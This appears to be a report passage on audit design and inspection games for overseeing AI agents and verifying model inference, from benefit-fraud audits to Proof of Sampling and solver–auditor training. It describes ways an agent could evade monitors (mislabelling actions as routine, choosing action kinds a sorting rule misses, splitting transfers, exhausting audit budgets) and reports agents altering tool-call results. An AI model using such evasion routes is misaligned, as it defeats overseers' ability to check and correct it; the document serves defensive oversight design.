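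### Security games for AI oversight

Airport police, the US Federal Air Marshals Service and the Coast Guard have used security games to plan patrols. In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo, Neoh and Tambe credit these games with saving the US government more than $100 million and propose three uses for the games in AI oversight.

One use of a limited audit budget is to protect training data. Developers train language models partly on people's judgements of which answers are better, and someone hired to judge could deliberately answer badly. Corrupting 1–5% of the judgements can noticeably change what a model produces. The developer would commit to rechecking judgements at random, with more checks on those that influence the model most. Annotators may learn which work tends to be rechecked, so Kim and colleagues consider it prudent to assume that an attacker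 knows the audit policy.

They also suggest using the games to divide reviewers among areas such as coding, medicine and law when testing a model before release. Medical errors can do more harm than coding errors, though they may be less common. Finally, they propose using the games to assign tasks to models that differ in cost and reliability.

Kim and colleagues apply the games to the people and institutions around AI and avoid treating the model itself as a player with goals. In the proposals on testing and task assignment, the attacker can also represent unintended failures.

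Their paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. It lists several obstacles, including how to estimate the payoffs and how to make the allocation reflect rare, severe failures instead of the average error. Another problem is that nobody can list everything an agent with access to a company's computers might damage, whereas an airport has a known set of terminals. The attacker in the standard game also strikes only once, but an agent could misuse payments and files on the same day.

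### Audit rates that depend on what people claim

An overseer can also base audit rates on what people report. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study this for fraud in benefits, loans and taxes. One of their examples is Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit for people with few assets. Each applicant knows their true situation but may report a false one. The overseer pays according to the report and audits each kind of report at its own rate.

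Suppose a benefit pays $100, $200 or $400 depending on need, and the penalty for a false claim is the payment plus $100. If the overseer audits a fraction *p* of $400 claims, someone entitled to $100 who claims $400 expects 400 − 500*p* dollars, so honesty pays at least as well when *p* is at least 60%. By the same reasoning, the overseer must audit at least a third of $200 claims. It can ignore $100 claims, since nobody gains by making a false one. If 7,000 people are entitled to $100, 2,000 to $200 and 1,000 to $400, the overseer needs about 1,270 audits. Auditing all claims at the same rate would require a 60% rate, or 6,000 audits.

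At an audit rate of exactly 60%, the person entitled to $100 is indifferent between honesty and fraud. Das and colleagues assume that indifferent people do whatever is worst for the overseer, so the rate has to be slightly higher. In their own example with two kinds of applicant, the overseer's guaranteed payoff is 0.25 at the threshold rate of 25% and close to 1.875 just above it. Because of this jump, there may be no exactly optimal rate, but they give a fast method for finding rates as close to optimal as the overseer wants.

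An adaptive overseer sets its audit rates after seeing how many applicants made each claim. It might, for instance, audit everyone if $400 claims were suspiciously common. Das and colleagues prove that this doesn't improve on the best fixed rates when the audit budget is unlimited. Applicants respond only to the rates that result, so any pattern of claims that is an equilibrium under an adaptive policy is also an equilibrium under some fixed rates. The proof assumes that penalties rise no faster, proportionally, than payments, and that no single applicant can noticeably change the number of people making each claim.

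A fixed budget makes the worst equilibrium a much greater threat. Suppose the overseer can run 3,000 audits, more than twice what it needs when everyone is honest. If all 10,000 people claim $400, each faces a 30% chance of an audit and can expect $250 on average from a false claim, which is more than the $200 or $100 they would get from an honest one. Widespread fraud then sustains itself by spreading the audits thinly. In their full analysis, Das and colleagues show that below a certain budget, here 4,000 audits, no audit policy can rule out this equilibrium.

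Overseers of AI agents could face a similar situation. An agent or its operator may label each action, for example as a routine edit or a change to a live system, and the overseer may use the label to decide how closely to look. An agent that mislabels its actions benefits most from the label that brings the fewest checks, so "routine" corresponds to the $400 claim and needs its own audits. Many agents running the same model might also start mislabelling actions at about the same time, so the assumption of a bad equilibrium is more plausible for them than it may be for thousands of unconnected benefit claimants.

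However, the results don't carry over directly. Das and colleagues assume that audits never miss a false report, and they leave imperfect audits and small numbers of agents to future work. Their overseer also weighs fraud against the cost of audits, and in some simulations it does best by letting people overclaim. That makes sense for small overpayments, but not for an agent that could delete a hospital's records.

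### One inspector and two operators

An overseer that deals with the same operators repeatedly can also base its audit rates on what past audits found. Landsberger and Meilijson suggested in 1982 that a tax authority could move taxpayers between a group that it audits rarely and one that it audits often. In 1984, Greenberg added a third group for taxpayers the authority audits every time from then on. *Optimal Dynamic Inspection* (Solan and Zhao, 2017) looks for the best scheme when one inspector must watch two operators and can visit only one per period.

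Suppose an operator gains 1 from a violation that escapes inspection and loses 0.7 from one the inspector sees. An operator that ignores the future complies only if its chance of inspection is at least 1/1.7, or about 59%. Deterring two such operators would take about 118% of the inspector's time.

Operators that care about future inspections are easier to deter, but no scheme can deter both of them forever. In the first period, at least one of the two has at most a 50% chance of being inspected. If that operator violates in the first period and complies from then on, it expects to gain at least 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15.

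The inspector therefore has to tolerate some violations, and the best scheme rewards operators by sometimes allowing them to violate. If the inspector catches an operator violating when it was supposed to comply, it inspects that operator in every later period. Otherwise, it keeps a score for each operator. An operator that passes an inspection gains points, and the operator that wasn't inspected loses points. The inspector then inspects the operator with more points less often, because that operator has more to lose.

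When one operator runs out of points, the inspector visits it 59% of the time from then on, which is just enough to make it comply. The inspector visits the other operator the remaining 41% of the time. After that operator next passes an inspection, it gets one period in each cycle when the inspector stays away and it can break the rules without being caught.

Only the difference between passing and failing an inspection affects what an operator does. Rewarding an operator that wasn't inspected wouldn't encourage compliance, because the inspector can't tell whether it complied. Still, it seems unfair to take points from an operator just because the inspector went elsewhere.

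If each violation counts as a loss of 1 and the players value each period 10% less than the one before, the inspector's expected loss is 0.36. The loss would be 7.456 under the best version of Greenberg's scheme, and 10 if the inspector always watched the same operator while the other violated. However, Solan and Zhao assume that inspections are perfect and that the inspector keeps to its announced scheme forever.

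The scheme also treats every violation as equally harmful. An overseer could reward a reliable operator by letting it skip a few minor formalities, but it couldn't allow a catastrophic violation. It would have to keep auditing dangerous actions at the full rate and relax only the audits of minor ones, which leaves it with a smaller reward to offer.

### Operators that are expensive to inspect

Some operators cost more to inspect than others, perhaps because they keep poor logs or use unusual software. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2024) models a customer that hires several firms and has a limited number of inspectors. Each firm can skip a costly safety step, but skipping it creates a risk of disaster. The customer pays each firm a share of the value it produces, unless a disaster occurs or an inspection finds that the firm skipped the step.

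Payment alone can't secure safe behaviour when disasters are rare enough. Suppose the safety step costs $1,000 and the firm's work is worth at most $50,000. Even if the customer paid the full value, a firm that skipped the step would lose, on average, at most $50,000 times the chance of disaster. If that chance is below 2%, the firm saves money by skipping the step. If the chance is one in a million, the work would have to be worth $1 billion before payment alone could be enough, so the customer has to inspect.

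When payment alone can be enough to make firms behave safely, the customer can either pay more or inspect more. Fallah and Jordan consider firms that are identical except that half cost more to inspect. They prove that once there are enough firms, the customer inspects only those that are cheaper to inspect. The other firms still behave safely in the model, but only because the customer pays them more.

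This gives firms a reason to make themselves hard to inspect. An overseer of AI agents could counter that by charging each operator for its own audits or by requiring logs in a standard format. Otherwise the operators with the least readable records may get the fewest audits, and they would have little reason to comply without the extra pay that keeps firms safe in the model.

Spreading inspections evenly can be wasteful even when the firms are identical. In one of Fallah and Jordan's examples, inspecting one firm 10 percentage points more often than the minimum benefits the customer more than inspecting two firms 5 points more often each.

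### Fifty high-stakes actions

Suppose 50 of the agent's 10,000 daily actions could be catastrophic. These high-stakes actions might be large transfers, deletions of data with no backup, or changes to the agent's own permissions. The overseer audits all 50 before execution and uses its other 150 audits on a random sample of the remaining 9,950 actions, a rate of about 1.5%. If all the catastrophic risk lies in those 50 actions, auditing one of them prevents about 200 times as much expected harm as auditing an action chosen at random from all 10,000.

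The overseer needs a rule to pick out the 50 high-stakes actions, and the rule will make mistakes. If it misses 10% of them at random, those actions go into the ordinary pool, where 98.5% go unaudited, so about 9.85% of all catastrophic actions go unaudited. But if the agent knows which kinds of action the rule misses and chooses only those kinds, the share rises to 98.5%.

| How the overseer spends its 200 audits | Catastrophic actions that go unaudited |
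|---|---|
| Uniform 2% sample | 98% |
| Targeted, and the rule misses nothing | 0% |
| Targeted, and the rule misses 10% at random | 9.85% |
| Targeted, and half of catastrophic actions are of a kind the rule misses | 49% |
| Targeted, and the agent always chooses a kind the rule misses | 98.5% |

In the worst case, targeting does only half a percentage point worse than uniform sampling, and in most cases it does far better, so it is worth using even with a mediocre rule. But an overseer who sees all 50 flagged actions pass their audits may wrongly conclude that the agent can't do serious damage.

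Imperfect audits make these figures worse. With the detection probability of 0.617 from Zhang and colleagues' tests, about 44% of catastrophic actions would get through even if the sorting rule missed only 10% at random. The overseer would have audited and approved most of those actions, so a better auditor would help more than a better sorting rule.

Targeting is limited by how well the overseer can recognise high-stakes actions in advance. A rule based on what an action can do, such as which database it can write to, is harder to evade than one based on the agent's description of it. But an agent can still split a large transfer into small ones, or put a destructive command inside a script with a harmless name. The overseer could treat every unfamiliar action as high-stakes, but if that rule flagged 500 actions a day, auditing them all would take two and a half times the audit budget.

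If flagged actions wait for a reviewer and others run immediately, an agent could also learn from the delays which kinds of action go unchecked. Holding some unflagged actions for a random time would make this harder, but would also slow the work. An agent might produce hundreds of harmless flagged actions to use up the audit budget, so flagged actions should wait until someone has reviewed them, however long the queue gets.

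### Why the ordinary pool still needs random audits

If the overseer spends all 200 audits on the actions that look most dangerous, an operator that knows this can commit other kinds of violations without any risk. Even reducing the audit rate for ordinary actions from 2% to 1.5% lowers the chance of catching at least one of 150 small violations from 95% to about 90%, assuming perfect audits. With a gain of 1, the penalty needed to deter these violations rises from 49 to about 65. If the penalty can't go above 49, the overseer needs 49 more audits a day to bring the ordinary pool back to 2%.

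The overseer can also find high-stakes actions that its sorting rule misses by randomly auditing the ordinary pool. Most high-stakes actions are legitimate, so an auditor may find a large but proper transfer there and correct the rule before anyone exploits the gap. If the rule misses five high-stakes actions a day, 150 random audits a day will find one about every 13 days, and 50 will find one about every 40 days. Without random audits, the overseer might not learn of the gap until an agent had used it.

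## Random re-execution in computing networks

Some computer networks pay strangers to run computations and, more recently, language models. In these networks, software already sets the audit rate and the penalty. This is an easy case for auditing because a violation is a wrong result, which re-execution can usually expose. The operator is whoever runs the server that does the work, and the network's rules take the place of the overseer.

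### Planted results

Early volunteer projects split a search into pieces and sent them to anyone with a spare computer. The New York Times reported that some participants in the search for alien radio signals had falsified their results. Paid participants have another reason to cheat, since they can claim money for work they skipped. Giving every piece to two people would expose most of the cheating but double the cost.

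Golle and Mironov (2001) proposed a check that requires less computation in *Uncheatable Distributed Computations*. Suppose a participant has to test a million inputs and report any that produce certain outputs. The organiser first runs the computation on ten of those inputs and adds the ten outputs to the participant's list of targets. The participant can't tell these planted outputs, called ringers, from the ones the organiser wants, and can find the matching inputs only by doing the work. A participant that tests half the inputs finds all ten ringers 0.1% of the time, and one that tests 90% finds them all 35% of the time.

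The number of ringers has to stay secret. A participant that knew there were ten could stop after finding the tenth, which would save about 9% of the work on average.

Golle and Stubblebine's *Distributed Computing with Payout* describes a related scheme for paid work, which assumes that participants want money. But Golle warned a newspaper that a single talented or lucky hacker could ruin a whole computation. A lazy participant might also ruin it by accident. A participant that skips 1% of its inputs passes the ringer test 90% of the time, and the skipped work hardly matters unless it includes the one result the project needs.

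Customers of a language-model service can also plant tests by sending prompts whose correct output they have already computed, but these prompts have to look like ordinary work. *HadAgent* (2026) describes a design for a network that serves AI agents, in which a coordinating server recomputes each result. The coordinators also periodically recompute a random subset of tasks from public benchmarks. A dishonest coordinator might recognise the benchmark questions and take care only with those.

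### Why checkers stop checking

A network without a central overseer also has to get its members to do the checking. On Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs as well as recording payments, members called miners competed to add the next batch of transactions. The rules required miners to check each other's transactions without pay. Miners who checked risked falling behind competitors, so skipping the check could be profitable.

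*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) describes the verifier's dilemma, in which a system that deters cheating leaves checkers with nothing to find. Rational checkers then stop checking, and cheating becomes safe again. The overseer in the inspection game without commitment has the same problem.

A bigger reward for catching cheats doesn't remove the dilemma. If a check costs one cent and catching a false result earns $10, checking is profitable only while more than one result in a thousand is false. *It Takes Two* (2024) states more generally that as cheating becomes rarer, any fixed reward eventually fails to cover the cost of checking. In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) blame the dilemma for a split in Bitcoin in July 2015 that temporarily disrupted the whole network.

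TrueBit, a protocol for outsourcing computations on Ethereum, forces an error in about one task in 1,000 so that there is always something for checkers to find. The server prepares a correct answer and an incorrect one, and commits to both before it learns which to submit. A random number, part of which only the server knows, then determines which one it must submit. Checkers can't predict forced errors, so they have a reason to check every task.

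A checker that finds a forced error wins a jackpot, which must cover the cost of all the checks that found nothing. With one forced error per 1,000 tasks and a cost of one cent per check, the jackpot must be at least $10. If a checker disputes an answer that the server was supposed to get right, the checker and the server repeatedly narrow the stretch of the computation where they disagree. If they halve it each round, they need about 30 rounds for a computation of a billion steps, and the miners then check only one step.

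Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate, however, that TrueBit's checking would add between 5 and 50 times the cost of the task itself. A server could also try to win the jackpot by submitting a wrong answer on purpose and challenging it under another name, so servers and checkers have to leave deposits larger than the expected jackpot.

*Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) also supports planting errors. In its simulations of Ethereum, miners were more tempted to skip checks when invalid transactions were rarer, and small miners were the most tempted. The paper suggests that designers of future networks might deliberately include some invalid transactions.

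### A sampling protocol for AI inference

Running a trained model to get an output is called inference. Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Proof of Sampling*, propose a protocol for inference that doesn't wait for volunteers to look for errors. It works as follows:

1. A customer sends a signed prompt to a server, A, which the protocol picks at random.
2. Server A returns its output with a signed hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the output changes at all.
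3. With probability *p*, the protocol picks a second server, B, and the customer sends it the same prompt. Otherwise A collects its reward, *R*.
4. The customer compares the two hashes. If they match, both servers collect *R* and the customer gets a small refund.
5. If the hashes differ, the servers in the network vote on who was dishonest, and a verdict needs a two-thirds majority. A dishonest server forfeits *S* from its deposit, and the customer gets its fee back plus a third of *S*.

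Let *C* be the cost of running the model once. A server that skips the work saves *C* and keeps that saving even if the audit catches it, but it then loses the reward and the deposit, *R* + *S*. The second server may be an accomplice, so *r* is the largest share of the network that one cheat controls. Honesty pays when

*p* > *C*/((1 − *r*)(*R* + *S*)).

This is the deterrence condition for an operator that keeps its gain, with *g* = *C*, *F* = *R* + *S* and *d* = 1 − *r*. Zhang and Wang set *R* at 1.2*C*, *S* at 150*C* and *r* at 10%, which gives an audit rate of 0.735%. A server that answers 10,000 prompts a day would face about 74 audits daily.

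They compare this with a system in which checkers decide whether to check. With the same reward and deposit, and a net gain of 100*C* for a successful challenge, 0.98% of answers would be undetected frauds. A customer who sends 50 prompts a day would receive a fraudulent answer about every two days. The sampling protocol avoids this because its software keeps drawing audits even when they find nothing, so it is in effect committed to checking.

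Both authors worked at Hyperbolic Labs, a company that sells computing power for AI, and they assumed their numbers rather than measuring them on a working network. The proof also assumes that two outputs match only if both servers did the work or they colluded. That assumption may fail when answers are easy to guess. If a model screens payments and approves 99% of them, a server that always answers "approve" gives the same output as an honest one 99% of the time. The required audit rate then rises a hundredfold, to 73.5%.

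Two servers can also produce matching outputs without colluding if both run the same compressed version of the model. If most of the network did this, an honest server's output would differ from the majority's and could lose the vote. The protocol therefore needs enough honest servers to start with, or a trusted copy of the model to settle disputes.

### When honest servers disagree

Comparing hashes also fails when honest servers produce different outputs, which they often do. Computers round decimal numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), such differences arise between types of hardware and sometimes between runs on the same machine. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words a model picks, and the rest of the text may then change too.

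*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which running one prompt 1,000 times through the same software, always choosing the most likely next word, produced 80 different outputs. Even if 921 runs agreed and the other 79 were each unique, two runs picked at random would differ about 15% of the time. Under Zhang and Wang's parameters, a server that forfeited its deposit at every mismatch would lose about 0.17*C* per answer on average, compared with a profit of only 0.2*C*.

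One solution is to make the arithmetic exactly reproducible. Zhang and Wang require either fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits, or slower arithmetic in software. They also give both servers the same random seed. The survey describes another system, RepOps, which fixes the order of operations so that different hardware gives identical results.

However, changing the arithmetic can change the model. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) prove computations on a fixed-point version of a language model. Over 334,705 positions in a test text, this version chose the same most likely next token as the original only about 85% of the time. A valid proof shows that the fixed-point version ran, but the customer may have wanted the original.

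The alternative is to accept small differences. Karvonen and colleagues have the server and the auditor use the same random seed. When a model generates text, it scores every possible next token, adds random noise determined by the seed, and picks the token with the highest total. The auditor runs the server's text through a trusted copy of the model and measures how far each token's total falls below that of the token the copy would have picked. A shortfall of 0.01 is probably due to rounding, while many large shortfalls suggest a different model.

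More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest servers and the auditor. The auditor averages the shortfalls over many tokens and flags the server if the average exceeds a threshold. Karvonen and colleagues set thresholds that would falsely flag about 1% of honest batches. At that rate, a server under Zhang and Wang's parameters would lose only about 0.01*C* per answer to mistaken penalties.

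### Catching a cheaper model

A server is more likely to run a cheaper model than to return nonsense. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, compare two Anthropic models on a public set of agent tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%. Opus cost 3.4 times as much to run, so a provider that secretly switched to Sonnet would cut its costs by 70%. A customer who knew both success rates and looked only at successes and failures would need about 120 tasks to have an 80% chance of noticing the switch, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

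Compression is another way to save money. A server can store the model's parameters in 4 bits each instead of 16, or store the model's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits. Karvonen and colleagues tested their method on three models with about a million tokens per setting. The table shows roughly how much text it needed:

| What the server changed | Text needed for reliable detection |
|---|---|
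| Parameters in 4 bits, or the wrong random seed | 100–500 tokens for the two smaller models |
| Working memory in 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 tokens for the two smaller models |
| Slightly more random word choice | A few thousand tokens, but unreliable for the largest model on mixed hardware |

On mixed hardware, differences that arise without cheating can hide a small violation. For the largest of the three models, one widely used software package differed from the reference about as much as 8-bit working memory did. Karvonen and colleagues left that package out of their main comparison for the model and note that users must decide which differences to accept. When the server and the auditor used the same hardware and software, the method detected even the smallest changes.

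The auditor needs less text if the server also sends a compressed record of the model's internal calculations. With this record, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit parameters. The record also solves the problem of the payment screener that always answers "approve", because producing a valid record requires running the correct model. However, a server could write any text and then run the model on it to produce a matching record, so the auditor still has to check how the server chose the tokens.

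Some designs also tolerate small errors more easily than others. In *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026), a secure processor checks part of a graphics chip's work and allows errors up to twice the largest seen in clean runs. It detected every corruption the researchers injected and rejected no clean run. But they ran each test only ten times and changed values at random by about 1%, whereas a cheat could choose changes just small enough to pass.

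These checks take less computing time than running the model twice, because an auditor can process finished text in parallel, while the server had to generate it one token at a time. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) puts the speed advantage at 3 to 10 times. At a 2% audit rate, checking would therefore add roughly 0.2% to 0.7% to the computing time needed to generate the text.

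The auditor needs a copy of the model, so outsiders cannot re-run models whose owners keep the parameters private. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) suggests asking a service that offers such a model the same simple question many times, for example to name a random number between 1 and 100. Each model has its own pattern of answers, so this can reveal a substitute. But the pattern cannot show whether the correct model produced a particular answer to a customer.

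Cryptographic proofs let someone check a model's computation without seeing its parameters, but they are slow. Lim and Yong reduce the time needed by proving only a sample. Their server commits to the intermediate results of the whole computation before it learns which parts it must prove. For Llama-2-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, the server proved 5 of 163 parts in 21 minutes, and checking the proof took 46 seconds. Two of the five parts are always the same and the other three are chosen at random, so the chance of covering a particular false part among the other 161 is 1.9%. Raising the chance of covering it at least once to 95% would take 160 independent audits of the same falsification.

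*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster design that opens only a few random paths through the computation. It reports that this cuts the server's extra work from minutes to milliseconds. The design's security depends on statistical differences between models, not on a full proof that the arithmetic was correct.

The randomness that selects the sample has to come from outside the server. Lim and Yong found that if the server's own commitment determines the sample, the server can keep changing the commitment until the sample misses the false parts. On GPT-2, a small model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. At that speed, the server would need about 20 attempts on average, or a quarter of a second, to evade a check that would expose the fraud 95% of the time.

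### Many small savings and one forged answer

Sampling works well against this kind of cheating because each cheat saves the server so little. Suppose running the model once costs one cent, which makes the deposit at risk in Zhang and Wang's example $1.50. A server that always skips the work is caught after about 151 answers on average. By then it has saved $1.51, and it loses the same amount when caught, so a slightly higher audit rate makes cheating unprofitable.

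Some serious harms also require many small deviations. A compromised server might steal a model by hiding pieces of it in ordinary outputs. At one bit per token, extracting 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each would take more than a trillion tokens, so random checks would have many chances to detect tokens that didn't match the seed.

A forged answer can be worth far more than the computation behind it. Suppose a program on a blockchain pays out $10,000 if a model decides that an insurance claim is valid. The claimant owns the server that runs the model and changes its answer from "reject" to "approve". If the audit rate is 0.735% and there is a 10% chance that the second server is an accomplice, the forgery has about a 0.66% chance of being caught. The claimant expects to gain about $9,934 and risks losing a $1.50 deposit.

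Zhang and Wang's general theorem allows for a gain larger than the saved computation, but their 0.735% figure does not. Let *V* be the value of the forged result, and suppose the payment goes through only if no audit exposes the forgery. The condition for honesty becomes

*p* > (*V* + *C*)/((1 − *r*)(*R* + *S* + *V*)).

With their parameters and *C* at one cent, no audit rate satisfies this once *V* exceeds about $13.50, because even if the protocol rechecked every answer, the second server would be an accomplice 10% of the time.

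At the original audit rate, protecting the $10,000 payment would require a deposit of about $1.5 million. If the protocol rechecked every answer that controls such a payment, a deposit of about $1,100 would be enough. With the $1.50 deposit, the protocol would have to send almost every such answer to four additional servers, so that a forger would need all four as accomplices.

These figures apply only if the program withholds payment until after any audit. Zhang and Wang say that customers need not wait, because the incentives make the first answer trustworthy. If the program pays at once and cannot recover the money, the forger keeps $10,000 even when an audit exposes the fraud. The deposit would then have to exceed the value of the forged result, even if the protocol checked every answer and no checker was an accomplice.

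TrueBit checks much more heavily but has a similar limit. In one of Teutsch and Reitwießner's calculations, honest checkers choose tasks at random, with an average of five per task, so a false answer goes unchecked about 0.7% of the time. A forger would profit on average if getting a false answer accepted were worth more than about 147 times what the forger loses when caught.

Teutsch and Reitwießner also describe an attack that can succeed even if someone catches it. Suppose the result of an urgent task controls a payment of 1,000 ether, Ethereum's currency, and the server's deposit is 10 ether. The party about to lose the 1,000 ether could act as the server and submit a wrong answer to cause a delay. If the delay saved it the 1,000 ether, it would be 990 ether better off even after losing the deposit. Teutsch and Reitwießner leave the person who sets the task to require a larger deposit,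 because the protocol can't measure what a false result is worth outside the network. They accept that "no penalty scheme can deter all such attacks".

Methods that tolerate numerical differences are worse at catching a single forged token. Karvonen and colleagues warn that with batches of several thousand tokens, their method checks the batch as a whole, not each answer in it. A server that gave 5,000 honest tokens and one forged "approve" would have a nearly perfect average. An auditor that looked for the largest single shortfall would be more likely to catch the forgery, unless the model was almost undecided between "approve" and "reject".

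### A harmful action that passes every comparison

Re-execution checks whether the declared model produced the output from the declared input. Suppose an agent's task is to free up disk space, and its model outputs a command to delete a hospital's only backup. A second server with the same model, prompt and seed produces the same command, so the hashes match and both servers receive their reward. If a server detected the danger and returned a harmless command instead, it would forfeit its deposit.

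An audit that detects nearly every falsified output can therefore have no chance of detecting a harmful decision that the model really made. Auditing every action or multiplying the deposit wouldn't help. The audit also fails when an agent follows malicious instructions on a web page, because the instructions are part of the input and the second server follows them too.

The input to a re-execution may also be false. Hua and colleagues note that when METR investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, it found agents altering what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed. Re-execution from an altered transcript could reproduce every later decision without revealing the alteration. To detect it, the auditor would need a separate record from the tool or from the system the tool changed.

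An overseer can check some decisions against written rules. Hua and colleagues distinguish objective rules, such as never sending money to a particular account, from subjective ones, such as never sending money to people the user doesn't like. Their deposit scheme for agents covers only objective rules. Under it, a provider can lose money even if its model ran exactly as declared. This allows a new kind of fraud, in which a user tricks the agent into breaking a rule and claims the payout. Hua and colleagues still hold the provider responsible, because an agent should keep to its rules even when someone tries to manipulate it.

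For actions that no written rule covers, the overseer could use a different trusted model to check whether the action was acceptable. A model with different training might detect that the backup was the hospital's only one. But models trained on similar data can miss the same problems, and malicious text in the record might mislead both. Two good models may also give different answers about a harmless action, such as which of two duplicate files to delete, and allowing for rounding differences will not resolve this.

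Zhang, Yang and Xu's language-model auditor has much higher error rates than a good re-execution check. If it had the same 61.7% detection rate and 7.4% false-alarm rate on single actions, deterring a violation with a gain of 1 and a penalty of 49 would require auditing about 3.7% of actions instead of 2%. At that rate, an honest operator with 10,000 actions a day would face about 27 false accusations a day, so it would be a mistake to take the operator's deposit automatically whenever the auditor reports a violation.

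A human reviewer can ask the hospital whether another backup exists or whether somebody approved the deletion. That takes time, and reviewers can disagree or, like Anthropic's testers, miss obvious dangers. An operator with a large deposit at stake will also want a chance to appeal. Re-execution is still worth doing alongside human review, because approving a model's decisions does little good if the server is secretly running a cheaper model.

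## Experiments that train language models under audits

Audits can lower the reward a language model receives for violations during training. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a numerical reward for each answer and becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer that scored well, so audits should make violations less common even if the model doesn't know they exist. A model in training can't read the audit rate in a protocol and work out whether cheating is worthwhile, as the owner of a server in a computing network can.

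Audits can deter an agent through training. They can also deter it at the moment of action, if it knows about them and weighs the chance of getting caught. Two studies from 2026 train models under audits. Several others leave the model unchanged and vary only what its instructions say about monitoring or fines.

### Training a solver and an auditor together

In the theory that Agarwal and colleagues set out, a solver answers questions and an auditor decides which answers to send for an expensive check. The solver gains *g* from a misaligned answer, such as a confident guess, because ordinary training tends to reward answers that sound right. If an audit exposes the answer, the solver keeps *g* but loses *F*. The auditor pays *c* for each audit, earns *b* for a catch, and loses a further *w* if the answer turns out to be fine. In equilibrium, the audit rate *p* and the share of misaligned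 answers *q* are

*p* = *g*/*F* and *q* = (*c* + *w*)/(*b* + *w*).

If *g* is 1, *F* is 50, *c* is 1, *b* is 20 and *w* is 4, the auditor checks 2% of answers and about 21% are misaligned. Doubling the solver's penalty halves the audit rate but leaves the share of misaligned answers unchanged, which is the paradox of penalties again. Doubling the auditor's reward for catching a misaligned answer cuts that share to about 11%.

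Good answers without audits would be best for the overseer, but that outcome is not an equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose to keep changing both models' rewards during training.

The experiment uses two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a coding model with 7 billion parameters. The solver writes a Python program for each problem or declines to answer. The auditor reads the program and either writes one test that it expects the program to fail or lets the program through. The benchmark's own tests then determine whether the program was correct.

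The overseer's values for each outcome stay fixed: 1 for a correct program that the auditor accepts, 0.5 for a wrong one that it catches, 0.1 for declining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for an undetected error. The training rewards are separate, and a controller picks them from eight sets. The default set gives the solver 1 for a correct program, 0.1 for declining, 0.1 for an undetected error and −1 for an error that the auditor catches. Other sets raise the penalty for a caught error to 1.8, reward declining more, or punish the auditor more for missing errors.

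Training lasts 80 rounds. In each round, the controller picks a set of rewards, trains the solver and then the auditor, and scores the pair on problems kept out of training, using the overseer's preferences. The controller is more likely to pick sets that have scored well recently, but it chooses with some randomness so that it still tries the others.

For comparison, Agarwal and colleagues trained one pair on the default rewards throughout, another on simple rewards of 0 or 1, and a solver by itself, all for the same total number of training steps. They counted wrong programs as a share of all responses to 200 held-out problems:

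| Training | Wrong programs |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Default rewards throughout | 59.8% |
| Rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |

The paper's 52% reduction is a drop from 59.8% to 28.6%. Much of it comes from the solver declining to answer more often. The solver was fairly good at choosing when to decline. When the researchers forced it to answer every problem, it failed on 86% of the ones it would have declined, compared with 58% of all problems.

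On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, the solver gave wrong programs 56.75% of the time, compared with 84% for the pair trained on rewards of 0 or 1. But it declined so often that it solved fewer problems than that pair, and it did worse than the model before training when scored by the overseer's preferences.

A low error rate can be misleading when a model is allowed to decline problems. In a separate run, Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver alone and gave it a reward of 0.1 for declining. It gave wrong programs only 1% of the time, because it declined 97.5% of the problems.

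It is also unclear how much the controller's choices helped. By the end, its estimates for the eight sets of rewards ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278, and it had used each set between 8 and 11 times in 80 rounds. Because it used the sets about equally often, picking them at random might have worked as well, but the paper doesn't report a test of this. Each main variant also had only one run, so luck may explain part of the difference.

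The results are evidence that audits deterred the solver through training. The solver's prompt contained no audit rate or penalty, and most of the improvement remained when the final solver was paired with the untrained auditor. By the overseer's preferences, the two untrained models scored −0.053 together. The final solver scored 0.213 with the final auditor and 0.176 with the untrained one.

### Whether the experiments test the paradox

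To test the prediction about penalties, an experimenter would change only the solver's penalty, train both models until their behaviour settled, and measure how often the auditor checked and how often the solver misbehaved. Agarwal and colleagues instead used a controller that switched between larger and smaller penalties within a single run, often changing other rewards at the same time, and they started each round from the previous round's models.

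The solver's rewards also differed from those in the theory, where an undetected bad answer earns more than a good one. By default, the solver gets 1 for a correct program and 0.1 for an undetected error, so it already has a strong reason to be right. Many of its errors are probably failures of ability, and it can choose only whether to guess.

In the pair trained on default rewards throughout, auditing collapsed. By round 46 the auditor was declining to test 99.7% of programs. Agarwal and colleagues explain that correct programs had become common, which left the auditor too little reason to test. That explanation doesn't fit the results very well, because the pair's score at that point (−0.166) means that wrong programs still outnumbered correct ones. Another possible cause is that the auditor lost 2 points for an invalid test and gained only 1 for a catch. An auditor that wrote one invalid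 test for every two catches would at best break even, however many errors there were to find.

Whatever the cause, the collapse left the solver with little reason to decline. Under the default rewards, a solver whose errors are always caught should answer only if it has at least a 55% chance of being right. If the auditor never checks, answering always earns at least as much reward as declining. The solver in this run kept giving wrong programs about 60% of the time.

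A simpler game could test the paradox more directly. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of social behaviour in language-model agents, includes a one-off inspection game with a gain of 4 from violating, a fine of 6 and an inspection cost of 1. If a caught player loses the gain, the equilibrium inspection rate is 40%. Raising the fine to 12 should reduce the inspection rate to 25% and leave the violation rate unchanged.

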